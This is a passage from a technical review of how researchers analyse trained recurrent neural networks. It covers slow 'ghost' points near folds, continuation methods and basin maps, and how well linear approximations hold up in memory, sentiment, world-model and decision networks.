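The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. The function q, half the squared speed, still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), and trajectories from a wide area converge on a common path past it. The Jacobian there has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2. (The author copy of the paper gives the second as −√2, but the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, −2.) The state therefore moves quickly toward the path and then drifts along it, in a direction where the linear part is zero.

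Let u be the distance along this path, measured as x₁ − ½. Averaging the two equations gives, approximately,

du/dt = −(a + u²)/2.

With a = 0.01, going from u = 0.5 to u = −0.5 takes about 55 units of time. In the linear system at the slow point, including its constant term, the speed is a/2 = 0.005 everywhere, so covering the same distance takes 200 units. That speed is correct at the slow point but too low everywhere else.

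The error grows as the system gets closer to the fold. At a = 0.0001 the passage takes about 620 units of time, but the constant-drift model gives 20,000. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, derive the general reason. The linear term vanishes along the direction of drift, so if all other directions are stable, the motion reduces, after rescaling, to

dκ/dt = r + κ²,

where κ is the position along the path and r measures how far the network is past the fold. During most of the passage, κ is about as large as √r, so κ² is about as large as r. However close the network is to the fold, the quadratic term matters as much as the drift, while cubic terms become negligible. An analyst who wants to predict how long a state will linger near a ghost therefore has to measure the curvature as well as the Jacobian.

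The passage time is proportional to 1/√r when r is small. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, notes that this rule holds for any generic fold in a smooth system with any number of variables.

*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) includes a model that uses a ghost as a timer, in which the slow passage stores how long the network should wait before acting. Dinc and colleagues trained the reduced equation on a similar task, where the output had to stay at 0 until a set time and then switch to 1. A state that starts at the slow point escapes after a time π/(2√r), so a delay ten times as long requires an r a hundred times smaller. For long delays, r is therefore so close to zero that a small change of weight or input can make it negative. A pair of fixed points then appears, and the state can get stuck, so that the output never switches.

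A slow point isn't always a ghost, though. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) defines a ghost as the state where a cost function, such as the squared speed, reaches a nonzero minimum once the parameter has passed the fold. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, object that some of these functions also have minima in systems that are slow for other reasons. For example, a state also slows down when it passes near a saddle or when some variables change much more slowly than others.

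Koch and Nandan therefore add the requirement that the slow point converge to the point where the fold occurs as the parameters approach a critical value. Their software, PyGhostID, searches simulated trajectories for ghosts. Koch and Nandan also allow ghosts with growing directions, which repel most nearby states, whereas Dinc and colleagues require all directions across the path to be stable. On either definition, one has to vary the weight to find out whether a small change would create an attractor nearby, because a low value of q alone does not show this.

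### Following a fixed point through a fold

Continuation is the standard way to compute how a fixed point moves as a parameter changes. The simplest version raises the parameter by a small amount and finds the new fixed point with Newton's method, starting from the old one. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly replacing it with its linearization, so continuation also uses Jacobians, but it recomputes them at every step.

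Simple stepping fails at a fold. Suppose it has followed the neuron's low memory up to b = 0.533 and then tries 0.543, where the only remaining fixed point is near 2.52. Newton's method may then find no solution or jump to a different branch, as *Adaptive stochastic continuation with a modified lifting procedure applied to complex systems* (2020) describes. Smaller steps don't help, because there is no nearby solution beyond the fold.

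Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids this by treating the network's state x and parameter λ as coordinates of a single point on a curve. *PAMPAC* (Aruliah, van Veen and Dubitski, 2013) describes the basic procedure, which runs as follows.

1. Start from a known fixed point z = (x, λ) and compute the tangent T, a vector of length 1 that points along the curve of fixed points.
2. Predict the next point by moving a distance h along the tangent, to z + hT.
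3. Correct the prediction with Newton's method. The corrected point ζ must be a fixed point, F(ζ) = 0, and must lie on the plane through the prediction at right angles to the tangent, T · (ζ − z) = h.
4. If Newton's method fails, reduce h and try again. If it succeeds, accept the point, compute a new tangent and adjust h.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian at the new point. If one has crossed zero, or a complex pair has crossed the imaginary axis, search between the last two points for the place where this happened.

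At the neuron's fold, the curve turns back in b, so its tangent points entirely along x. A step of 0.1 moves x from −0.881 to −0.781 without changing b. The correction then keeps x fixed and lowers b to 0.526, which gives a point on the unstable branch. If the procedure continues, it passes through x = 0 at b = 0, turns again at b = −0.533, and then follows the high memory upward. A single run from the low memory therefore finds all three fixed points that exist without input.

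At a fold, the network's Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue, so Newton's method cannot solve for the state alone. Pseudo-arclength continuation works there because it also lets the parameter change during the correction. It adds a column for the parameter and a row for the tangent to the Jacobian, and the enlarged matrix is invertible. For the neuron at its fold, this matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics* (2024) points out that the tangent prediction also makes the method more likely to stay on the same branch where two branches cross.

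Step 5 needs care because bifurcations can go undetected. The software in *pde2path* (2012) detects places where branches cross by checking for a change in the sign of a determinant, then locates them by repeatedly halving the interval. The sign changes only if an odd number of eigenvalues cross zero, so the test misses two crossings within one continuation step. A Hopf bifurcation also leaves the sign unchanged, because the product of a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues is positive.

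*The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) uses a different determinant for Hopf bifurcations. It is zero whenever two eigenvalues sum to zero. This also happens at a saddle with eigenvalues such as 1 and −1, so Beer has to exclude such saddles separately.

For very small networks, Beer derives formulas for where the bifurcations lie in the space of all weights and inputs. A single neuron has two parameters, a self-weight and a total input, and the formulas locate all of its bifurcations. After a change of variables, they give the same folds at b = ±0.533 as above. The curves of folds meet at a sharp corner, called a cusp, at w = 1 and b = 0, where the pitchfork occurs.

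A network of two neurons has six parameters, one of three has twelve and one of four has twenty. For a two-neuron example, Beer plots the curves along which folds and Hopf bifurcations occur as the two inputs vary. From special points on these curves, Beer uses continuation to trace homoclinic bifurcations, which one could not find by examining any single fixed point. With three neurons, some of the bifurcation conditions already require numerical solutions, and with four, Beer illustrates only one new type of bifurcation. Nobody could draw such a map for a thousand units, so researchers follow particular branches in larger networks.

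A branch may not connect to the others. If the neuron has a constant input of 0.05 and its weight rises from 0.5 to 2, continuation follows the one initial fixed point up to the high memory. It misses the low memory, which appears on a separate curve at w ≈ 1.18. *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams* (2016) addresses this with deflation, which modifies the equations so that Newton's method can no longer converge to solutions already found, then uses those solutions as starting points for a new search. This can find separate branches, but a failed search doesn't prove there are none.

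### Global continuation

In *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026) start from the attractors instead of a single branch. They call the methods above local continuation. Their own method simulates the system from many starting states at each parameter value and records where each run ends up.

Its central component is a basin map, a procedure that takes a starting state, runs the system, and returns a number identifying the attractor it reached. Datseris and colleagues describe three kinds:

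- One divides the state space into cells and recognizes an attractor when the trajectory keeps returning to cells it has already visited. It needs no prior knowledge of the attractors, but becomes slow for systems with hundreds of dimensions or more.
- Another summarizes each trajectory by statistics, such as its average and variability, and groups similar trajectories. It can handle very large systems, but the analyst must choose statistics that distinguish the attractors.
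- A third checks which of several known attractors the trajectory approaches. It is useful for refining results but cannot discover anything new.

The method first applies the basin map to a sample of starting states at the initial parameter value. This gives a list of attractors and an estimate of each one's basin fraction, the share of starting states that lead to it. The method then takes a few points from each attractor as seeds, moves the parameter one step, and runs the system from the seeds and a large new sample. The seeds help track an attractor whose basin has become very small, and the new sample can find attractors that did not exist before.

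The last step is to match the attractors at the new parameter value to the old ones. By default, the method first pairs the two whose centers are closest, then the next closest pair, and so on. The analyst can set a maximum distance or use another measure, such as the difference between two cycles' periods. An attractor without a match gets a new label.

### A two-bit memory across a range of networks

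Datseris and colleagues used global continuation to examine when an echo state network performs a memory task well. Training such a network changes only the output weights and leaves the random internal weights fixed. The task was a two-bit version of the three-bit memory task, so the networks had four memories to store. Each network had 500 units and, like the three-bit network, received its own outputs as feedback.

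They varied the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the random internal weight matrix, and trained new output weights for each value. They then estimated each attractor's basin fraction and the smallest input that could move the network from one attractor to another, which they call an excitability threshold. Sussillo and Barak had measured such a threshold for a single switch by testing pulses of increasing height.

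The error was lowest when the only attractors were four fixed points, one for each class, their basins were all fairly large and similar in size, and the thresholds were neither very low nor very high. At spectral radii below 0.4, the networks had many additional attractors, including periodic ones. As the radius approached 1, the number of attractors again differed from the number of classes, and the thresholds fell.

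At radii of 1.1 to 1.2, the networks again had the correct number of fixed-point attractors, but their error was higher. Some switches now required so little input that the networks could make them by mistake, and others required so much that the networks could fail to make them when they should. Counting the attractors and checking that their eigenvalues were stable would not have revealed either problem.

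Datseris and colleagues overstate the evidence for a cause when they write that the analysis helps show "exactly why" the error is lowest where it is. Each spectral radius belongs to a separately trained network, and the number of attractors, the basins and the thresholds all differ between networks. Separating their effects would require changing the thresholds while keeping the attractors and basins roughly the same.

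### What each method can miss

Local continuation locates a bifurcation precisely, identifies its type, and follows unstable states, including the saddles that explain how a memory network switches. But it follows one branch at a time, and the analyst must supply a starting point for each. Datseris and colleagues argue that local continuation would have been impractical for the echo state networks, which go through a long series of bifurcations at radii between 0.3 and 0.6 and must be retrained at each radius.

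Global continuation finds coexisting attractors, including cycles and chaotic attractors, without such help. In a model of a mechanical system with impacts, it found an attractor that an earlier study using local continuation had missed. The attractor had a small basin, and its branch did not connect to the ones the earlier study had followed.

Finding a small basin still depends on luck. If an attractor's basin contains a fraction f of the starting states, then n random starts find it with probability

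1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a basin contains one state in a thousand, 1,000 random starts have a 63% chance of finding its attractor, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. This fraction also depends on the region from which the analyst draws the starting states. Large parameter steps can also miss folds. In the decision network with four folds, a step of 0.05 could skip the entire interval in which they occur.

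Ghosts also cause problems for global continuation, because an analyst who ends a simulation too early can mistake a slow region for an attractor. The neuron with b = 0.54 spends about 35 units of time between −1.2 and −0.6. If each simulation lasted only 30 units, many runs would end there, and the analyst might conclude that the low memory still existed. Local continuation would show that it had vanished at b = 0.533.

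Global continuation also gives less information about what kind of bifurcation has occurred. Datseris and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that the bifurcation is local if an attractor's basin fraction falls smoothly to zero before the attractor disappears, and otherwise global, like the homoclinic one. The neuron is a counterexample, because its low memory disappears in a fold, which is a local bifurcation, yet the basin vanishes suddenly. For starting states spread evenly between −3 and 3, the low memory's basin fraction is 50% at b = 0 and still 36% at b = 0.53, but zero at b = 0.54. The distance from the memory to the edge of its basin gives a better warning, since it falls from 1.92 to 0.13 as b rises from 0 to 0.53. The software can track this distance too.

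Global and local continuation work well together. In one example, Datseris and colleagues started local continuation from the attractors found by global continuation. This combination can find the coexisting attractors and locate the folds exactly, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list of fixed points.

Folds allow a partial check on the fixed points found in a network. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of growing directions and −1 if it has an odd number. A fold creates or removes one of each, so the total stays the same, and pitchforks and Hopf bifurcations don't change it either. If all the recurrent weights of a tanh network are gradually reduced to zero, a single attractor remains, with a total of +1. Because tanh is bounded, no fixed point can arrive from infinity or escape to it during this process. The original network's total must therefore also be +1, as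 long as none of its fixed points has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

The neuron without input passes this check, since its two memories and one unstable point give 2 − 1 = 1. The 26 fixed points that Sussillo and Barak found in their three-bit network fail it, because eight attractors, sixteen saddles with one growing direction and two points with four give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6. At least seven more fixed points with an even number of growing directions must exist, and some could be attractors. The 26 points are therefore an incomplete map of the network, though this does not affect the one switch that Sussillo and Barak tested with pulses.

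## How accurate linear approximations proved in trained networks

One can check a linear approximation directly by running it alongside the network and measuring how far apart their states are. This distance depends heavily on whether the approximation predicts one step or many.

In a one-step test, the linear system starts from the network's actual state, predicts the next state, and then starts again from the network's new state, so errors have no time to build up. In a many-step test, the linear system continues from its own predictions. Suppose it makes the same small error ε at every step, along a direction with eigenvalue λ. After n steps, the total error is

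ε(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = ε(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

If a linear approximation adds an error of ε at each step along a direction with eigenvalue 0.8, the accumulated error never exceeds 5ε. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, it reaches about 160ε after 175 steps, or typically about 12ε if the errors have random signs and partly cancel. A network needs eigenvalues close to 1 to remember something for long, so approximation errors build up most along the directions in which it stores information.

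The same gap appears in networks that imitate other systems. *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* (2026) points out that an echo state network can be accurate along its training data but have a large error once it runs on its own predictions.

### The right frequency without the amplitude

In the sine-wave network that Sussillo and Barak trained, the eigenvalues at the fixed point inside each loop gave nearly the right frequency, even though the state circles far from that point. They compared only the frequencies and did not run the linear systems forward. For the four slowest of the 51 waves, the network had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside because the one inside fit the pattern from the other 47 waves.

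Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, varying the type of network, the response curve, the number of units, the penalty on large weights and the random starting weights. In the sine-wave task, they again found one fixed point for each frequency, with a slightly unstable rotation whose speed generally matched the target. They attribute the small mismatches, which differed systematically between types of network, to the nonlinear terms.

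A correct frequency does not explain the amplitude, however. Consider a state that circles the origin at distance r and angle θ:

dr/dt = 0.05r − cr³

dθ/dt = 0.3

For any positive c, the eigenvalues at the origin are 0.05 ± 0.3i. The linear system rotates at the right speed, but the state's distance from the origin nearly triples with each turn. In the full system, the state settles on a circle of radius √(0.05/c), which is 1 for c = 0.05 and 2 for c = 0.0125. The Jacobian at the origin is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the radius.

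Sussillo and Barak also checked that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one, but a nonlinear term that small can still set the amplitude of an oscillation. In the example with c = 0.05, the linear term on the circle is six times as large as the nonlinear one. Most of the linear term only moves the state around the circle. The part that points outward has a size of 0.05, and the nonlinear term exactly cancels it.

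The eigenvalues do not determine the frequency either. If dθ/dt were 0.3 + 0.1r², the eigenvalues would stay the same, but a state on the circle of radius 1 would rotate at 0.4. The good match in the trained networks suggests that their rotation speed depends little on the distance from the fixed point. Explaining the height of the wave requires analyzing the limit cycle.

### A chain of linear systems

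Sussillo and Barak ran linear systems forward for their 100-unit network that outputs the average of the last two input pulses. The network stores the two pulse values on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. With each new pulse, it must store the new value as the latest and move the previous latest value into second place.

To replace the network with a chain of linear systems, Sussillo and Barak collected 2,000 slow points on the sheet, with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter cutoff would have made each linear system more accurate but left parts of the sheet uncovered.

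1. Find the slow point closest to the current state.
2. Compute the velocity from the linear system at that point, including the constant drift.
3. Move the state at this velocity for a short time.
4. Repeat from the new state, switching to another slow point if one is now closer.

For each slow point, the full network first processed a one-second pulse of random height. The network and the chain then ran separately from the resulting state for 20 seconds, and Sussillo and Barak used linear regression to decode the two stored values from each. The mean squared difference was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the older one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1.

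Over many steps, the chain of linear systems did well on the new value but less well on the older one. The full network is far more accurate, with a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁷ in its output. Sussillo and Barak used the full network during the pulse because the input was strong, so the linear systems didn't have to handle that part. Each run covered only one pulse, so the test doesn't show how errors would build up over a series of them. The chain also uses a nonlinear rule to switch between its linear systems.

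### Classifying reviews

Later tests used networks that read real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to classify restaurant, business and movie reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets.

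Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve when the LSTM's input was switched off. At these points, disturbances last for about 1,000 words along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two, compared with about 175 words in the average Yelp review. Positive words push the state one way along the curve and negative words push it the other, so its position keeps a running total. Such a curve is an approximate line attractor, a one-dimensional continuous attractor. When they started the full LSTM at random states from its normal range and gave it no input, its state almost stopped moving within a few steps, which supports this account.

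They then measured the approximation error at each word by computing the next state with both the LSTM and the linear system at the nearest fixed point, then dividing the magnitude of the difference by the magnitude of the LSTM's state vector. This one-step error was around 10% across many test reviews. Over many steps, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

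An error of 10% may be larger than it sounds, because the measure divides the error by the length of the state vector, not by the distance the state moves. If a word moves the state by a tenth of the state vector's length, a model that predicts no movement also has an error of 10%.

A linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Adding up evidence linearly is therefore almost enough for this task, as the line-attractor account implies. That account roughly describes what the LSTM computes, but the linear systems computed from the LSTM's Jacobians can't replace the LSTM because they are too inaccurate to add up the evidence over a whole review.

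The other network types and review datasets gave similar results, except that a network without gates, trained on the Yelp reviews, had an unstable oscillation.

### Words that change the effect of other words

The linear system at a single fixed point adds up the separate effects of all the words, so it predicts that "bad" has the same effect after "not" as after "the". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, showed that this leaves out part of what the networks learn. They studied a GRU, another gated network, trained on the Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words in each test review, the GRU's accuracy dropped by about 4%, to near that of a model that ignores word order.

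To find the words responsible, they used the input Jacobian, which shows how the next state depends on the input word instead of on the current state. They measured how much reading each of the 10,000 most common words changed this matrix. The change was small for most words but large for "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Some less obvious words, such as "zero" and "poisoning", also had large effects.

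These modifier words push the state away from the line attractor. The state returns over the next five to ten words, and until then the network responds differently to input words. After "extremely", both positive and negative words have a stronger effect. After "not", positive words count as more negative and negative words as more positive.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo still used local linear analysis, but at the states the network reaches after a modifier, which lie away from the fixed points. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance among these states. To describe how the input Jacobian changes, they added terms proportional to the state's displacement along a few such directions. One term accounted for 83% of the variation across modifiers, two for 96% and three for 98%. Each term multiplies the state by the input, which no linear system can do.

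They also tested whether the GRU uses these directions. Removing them from the state at every step disrupted how the GRU handled context, but it still added up positive and negative words. The GRU's starting state also lies off the line attractor. It has the same kind of effect as "extremely", giving the first words of a review extra weight. Removing the modifier directions from the starting state alone lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, while removing two random directions had no such effect.

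Finally, they added modifiers to a simple word-counting model, along with extra weight for the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. Because this test used whole reviews instead of single steps, it is strong evidence that the mechanism they found accounts for most of the GRU's advantage over word counting. However, they fitted the simple model to the reviews, so its success does not show that the GRU's own Jacobians would be accurate over a whole review.

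### A network trained to fit its linear approximation

Smith and colleagues tried to make linearization work over many steps by changing how the network is trained. They trained a network together with a switching linear model that shares its weights. At each step, a small auxiliary network takes the linear model's current state and outputs a point to linearize around. The linear model then uses the main network's Jacobians at that point to predict the next state. The training objective penalizes both models' errors on the task, linearization points that are not fixed points of the main network, and differences between the two models' states.

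Smith and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with trials of 25 steps. They trained a 100-unit GRU on the three-bit memory task, and a 128-unit network without gates on a task where a context signal determined which of two noisy inputs to add up and which to ignore. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and linearized them at the fixed or slow point nearest to each state. They trained ten networks per method and measured the same relative error as in the sentiment study, averaged over test trials.

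When the ordinary linearizations were run forward, their errors grew until the trajectories diverged, so they could be scored only one step ahead, restarting from the network's true state each time. The switching model ran through whole trials on its own predictions and still had a considerably lower relative error on both tasks.

On the memory task, joint training changed how the network stores its memories and made it easier to linearize, so the switching model's accuracy does not show that linear approximations of ordinary networks are accurate. The ordinary GRU had stable fixed points at the eight memories and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had almost neutral fixed points at the memories and more of them in between, but no saddles. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a fully trained ordinary GRU.

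On the task with two noisy inputs, joint training improved the approximation while leaving the arrangement of fixed points much the same. This is better evidence that switching between linear systems can describe the usual solution. But the penalty on differences between the two models could have weakened the network's nonlinear terms without visibly changing its fixed points.

In their large survey of networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had tested ordinary networks on the same task in another way. They gave the linear system at each fixed point a single relevant input of size 1, which a perfect integrator would add to its output in full. The amount added differed somewhat from 1, and the size of the difference depended on the type of network. This test measures the response to one input, so it doesn't show how errors add up when a new input arrives at every step.

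Ordinary networks add up the relevant input by moving along a line of approximate fixed points, with one line for each context. Qian and Pehlevan showed that the task doesn't require this solution by training a network whose activity did not follow fixed or slow points, and whose linearizations lacked the nearly neutral direction that normally stores the total. How well linearization works on one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on another that performs the same task.

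The clearest success that Smith and colleagues report comes from brain recordings. They used joint training in a model of 202 neurons recorded while a monkey made reaching movements under 108 conditions. The auxiliary network produced slightly different points at different times, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system described the network's activity throughout the 0.9-second trials. Its four main rotation frequencies closely matched those from a separate method that finds rotations directly in the network's states. Here, too, joint training did not dramatically change the model's fixed points.

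### Twenty steps ahead in a world model

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer measurement, using LeWM, a network that predicts how an action, such as moving a cube, will change the image of a scene. LeWM compresses each image into a vector, then predicts the next vector from recent ones and the action. A planner chooses a series of actions by feeding LeWM's predictions back into it.

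Let δ(t) be the difference between the predicted and actual vectors after t steps, and ε(t) the new error that LeWM makes at step t. Then

δ(t) = J(t)δ(t−1) + ε(t) + r(t),

where J(t) is the Jacobian at the actual vector and r(t) is what the linear part leaves out. If the Jacobian changes at a limited rate L from one state to another, the size of r(t) is at most L/2 times the square of the previous difference. Doubling the difference can therefore quadruple the part that the linear account misses.

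Zhang and colleagues calculated the total error without r(t) and compared it with the actual error. The discrepancy was about 10% of the actual error after 5 steps and 49% after 20. Nonlinearity may not explain all of it, because LeWM also uses earlier vectors and the calculation ignored errors passed on through them. However, the test favored linearization by using a new Jacobian at each state along the actual path, while an explanation based on fixed points has to use Jacobians from elsewhere.

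*Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) derives a similar formula for another kind of network. It warns that the nonlinear remainder may matter once the difference is large or the product of successive Jacobians strongly amplifies errors.

Zhang and colleagues also built a model called SALT, whose Jacobian depends on the action but not on the state, so r(t) is always zero. Its one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as high as LeWM's. Yet the planner reached its goal more often with SALT in all four test environments, though in one the difference was less than a percentage point. The average success rate was 92.7% with SALT and 82.7% with LeWM. SALT was trained on five-step predictions and LeWM on single steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of linearity. It does show that a model with a lower one-step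 error can be worse for planning several steps ahead. Because SALT isn't an approximation of LeWM, its success isn't evidence that a linearized LeWM would work as well.

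## Three trained networks analysed again with nonlinear models

One can fit a single small nonlinear equation that covers several fixed points, or a fixed point and the cycle around it, instead of switching between many linear systems. In October 2025, Marraffa and colleagues did this for three kinds of network that other researchers had explained through fixed and slow points. They replaced networks of 100 or 256 units with equations in one or two variables.

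### Spectral submanifolds

In the linear system at a fixed point, the directions of fastest growth or slowest decay span a line or a plane. A state that starts on this line or plane stays on it in the linear system, but in the full network the nonlinear terms usually push it off. Under fairly mild conditions, the full network has a curve or surface that is tangent to the line or plane at the fixed point, and states that start on it stay on it. Several such curves or surfaces may exist, and mathematicians call the unique smoothest one a spectral submanifold. If decay is fast in the remaining directions, nearby states soon reach the spectral submanifold and then move along it.

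A system of two variables shows what this adds:

dx/dt = x − x³

dy/dt = 10(x² − y)

The system has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The eigenvalues at the origin are 1 and −10, so a linear reduction to one variable would keep the x-axis. But any state on the x-axis other than the origin leaves it, because y rises there. The invariant curve is y ≈ 0.83x² near the origin and passes through all three fixed points. Motion along it follows dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at x = 1 and x = −1 and a boundary between them at x = 0. The linear system at the origin gives only dx/dt = x.

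Marraffa and colleagues obtain such equations as follows.

1. Hold the input constant, remove the noise, and find a fixed point of the network.
2. Compute the eigenvalues there, look for a large gap between their real parts, and keep the directions above the gap. Their number d is the number of variables in the reduced equation.
3. Check for resonances. A smooth surface may not exist if an eigenvalue outside the chosen group is a whole-number combination of those inside it, such as −2 when the group contains −1.
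4. Simulate the network from many starting states. Write each state as a displacement y from the fixed point, and its position along the chosen directions as η = Vᵀy, where the columns of V are those directions.
5. Fit the surface y = Vη + Hφ(η). Here φ(η) lists the products of the reduced variables from second order upward (η₁², η₁η₂ and so on), and the coefficients H minimize the squared distance between the simulated trajectories and the surface.
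6. Fit a polynomial equation for dη/dt to the same trajectories.
7. Run this equation from new states, use the surface to convert the results back into activities of all the units, and compare them with the network.

Fitting the coefficients to trajectories can give a very different model from computing them from derivatives at the fixed point. For the one-neuron network with two memories, the derivatives at 0 give the fifth-order polynomial x − ⅔x³ + (4/15)x⁵, which is zero only at x = 0, so both memories are missing. The polynomial 0.792x − 0.290x³ + 0.0207x⁵, which matches the neuron's velocity at ±1, ±2 and ±2.5, has fixed points at ±1.93, close to the true memories at ±1.915. But it also has two false fixed points near ±3.21, beyond which the state grows without limit. A fitted polynomial is therefore reliable only in the range the training trajectories cover.

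### The line-attractor account of decisions

The first network makes decisions that depend on context. The usual explanation comes from Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of moving colored dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main color, depending on a cue, while recording neurons in and around the frontal eye field, an area involved in choosing eye movements. Irrelevant motion hardly affected the monkeys' choices, yet motion signals reached this area at similar strength whether or not they were relevant, so the brain did not seem to be filtering out irrelevant motion before it got there.

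To find out how else the selection could work, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received a noisy motion signal, a noisy color signal and a constant signal indicating the context, and had to end each trial with an output of 1 or −1. They then searched for the network's fixed points with the motion and color signals switched off.

In each context, the fixed points lay roughly along a line that ended in two attractors, one for each choice. At the points between them, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the rest were strongly negative. The direction with the near-zero eigenvalue pointed toward the neighboring fixed points. A state pushed off this approximate line attractor quickly returned to it, though not necessarily to the same place. As in the sentiment networks, the state's position along the line stored a running total. Only the line for the current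 context existed at any time.

This leaves the question of why only relevant evidence moves the state along the line. A linear system of two variables can do this:

dx/dt = ay

dy/dt = −y

Here x is the position along the line and y is the distance from it. Suppose a pulse of motion moves the state by (1, 1) and a pulse of color moves it by (1, −1). As y decays, x changes by a times the starting value of y. With a = 1, the motion pulse ends at x = 2 and the color pulse at x = 0. With a = −1, these endpoints are swapped. Yet each pulse initially moves the state by 1 along the line in both contexts.

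The final change in x is the dot product of the pulse with (1, a), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. It is the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the eigenvalue zero, while the line follows the right eigenvector. In their network, the selection vector at every fixed point along the line had a large component along the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one.

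They tested this by starting the full network at its fixed points and giving it one-millisecond pulses. The linear systems closely predicted its average response, which is good evidence for how the network selects brief, small inputs. The idea is still in use. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* derives its possible solutions to such tasks from the same dot product. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) examines how to distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input.

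### A boundary that moves with the input

Marraffa and colleagues analyzed a different network trained on this task. It has 100 units and is one of 20 networks that Krause, Cook and colleagues trained from different random weights in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022). Valerio Mante co-wrote all three papers, so the new account is partly his own revision of the original.

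With the sensory inputs off, Marraffa and colleagues found an attractor near the origin, where trials begin. One of its eigenvalues is much closer to zero than the others, so nearby states first converge to a curve and then move slowly along it toward the attractor. They interpret the line attractor's slow points as states along this curve. Without sensory input, the network does not reach either choice attractor from its usual starting states.

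Once the sensory input is strong enough to remove the attractor near the origin, a fixed point that is unstable in one direction separates the two choice attractors. The fitted curve runs from this point to both attractors, and a fifth-order polynomial in one variable reproduces all three fixed points. On average, the simulated trajectories lay about 0.007 from the curve, and the polynomial's trajectories had a mean error of about 0.03. For the model with the inputs off, both errors were about 0.05.

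The input determines the network's choice by moving the unstable point. When the relevant input is positive, this point lies closer to the negative choice, so a state that starts near the origin is in the basin of the positive choice. Similarly, a positive input to the one-neuron network lowers the unstable point, so a state at 0 goes to the high memory. With one variable and a constant input, this is equivalent to saying that the input pushes the state upward.

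For a network with 100 units, Marraffa and colleagues projected the input vector onto the curve for a relevant input of 0.036, a value used in training. The projection points toward the wrong choice, but the network chooses correctly because its starting state is in the correct basin. They conclude that the direction of the input vector does not by itself determine the decision.

This result rules out the idea that each input pushes the state directly toward its choice. Mante and colleagues had already rejected that idea, because motion pulses had similar projections onto the line in both contexts but very different effects. In the linear example with a = −2, the pulse (1, 1) first moves the state by 1 in the positive direction, but the state ends at −1. The selection vector account is therefore compatible with a projection that points away from the final choice. Challenging that account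 would require showing that the dot product with the selection vector also predicts the wrong choice, which Marraffa and colleagues do not report.

Their model describes context more fully than separate linear systems can. They set the two sensory inputs to −0.15 and 0.15 and gradually changed the context signal from one context to the other. No fixed points appeared or disappeared, but about halfway through this change the boundary moved past the starting state, which reversed the choice. Changing the irrelevant input between −0.036 and 0.036 barely affected the dynamics.

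The relevant input is harder to model because its four folds near zero remove the unstable points that the models start from. No single polynomial covers the whole range of inputs, although a slow curve persists throughout. The weakest training inputs, ±0.009, lie in the range where these folds occur, so the two-basin account may not apply to the hardest trials, where adding up noisy evidence matters most.

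The two accounts make different predictions if the evidence stops before the network has decided. On a perfect line attractor, the state would stay where it was and preserve the partial total indefinitely. In the network of Marraffa and colleagues, after a long delay the state would have either returned to the attractor near the origin or continued to one of the two choices. The accounts also differ while evidence is arriving. A line attractor gives early and late signals equal weight, but with two basins early signals should count for more, because a state far from the boundary needs a large push to get back across it. The models describe only constant inputs or the average of a noisy input, so this difference in weighting is still untested.

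Much of the older account is still accurate over the length of a trial. The original network added up evidence almost perfectly. Mante and colleagues also trained a network without internal noise and only on strong signals, so it did not need to add up evidence for long. This network developed a saddle instead of a line, and its state quickly drifted from the saddle to one of two attractors, much as in the new account. The selection vector also explained how this network chose between inputs, so that explanation does not require a line of truly neutral points.

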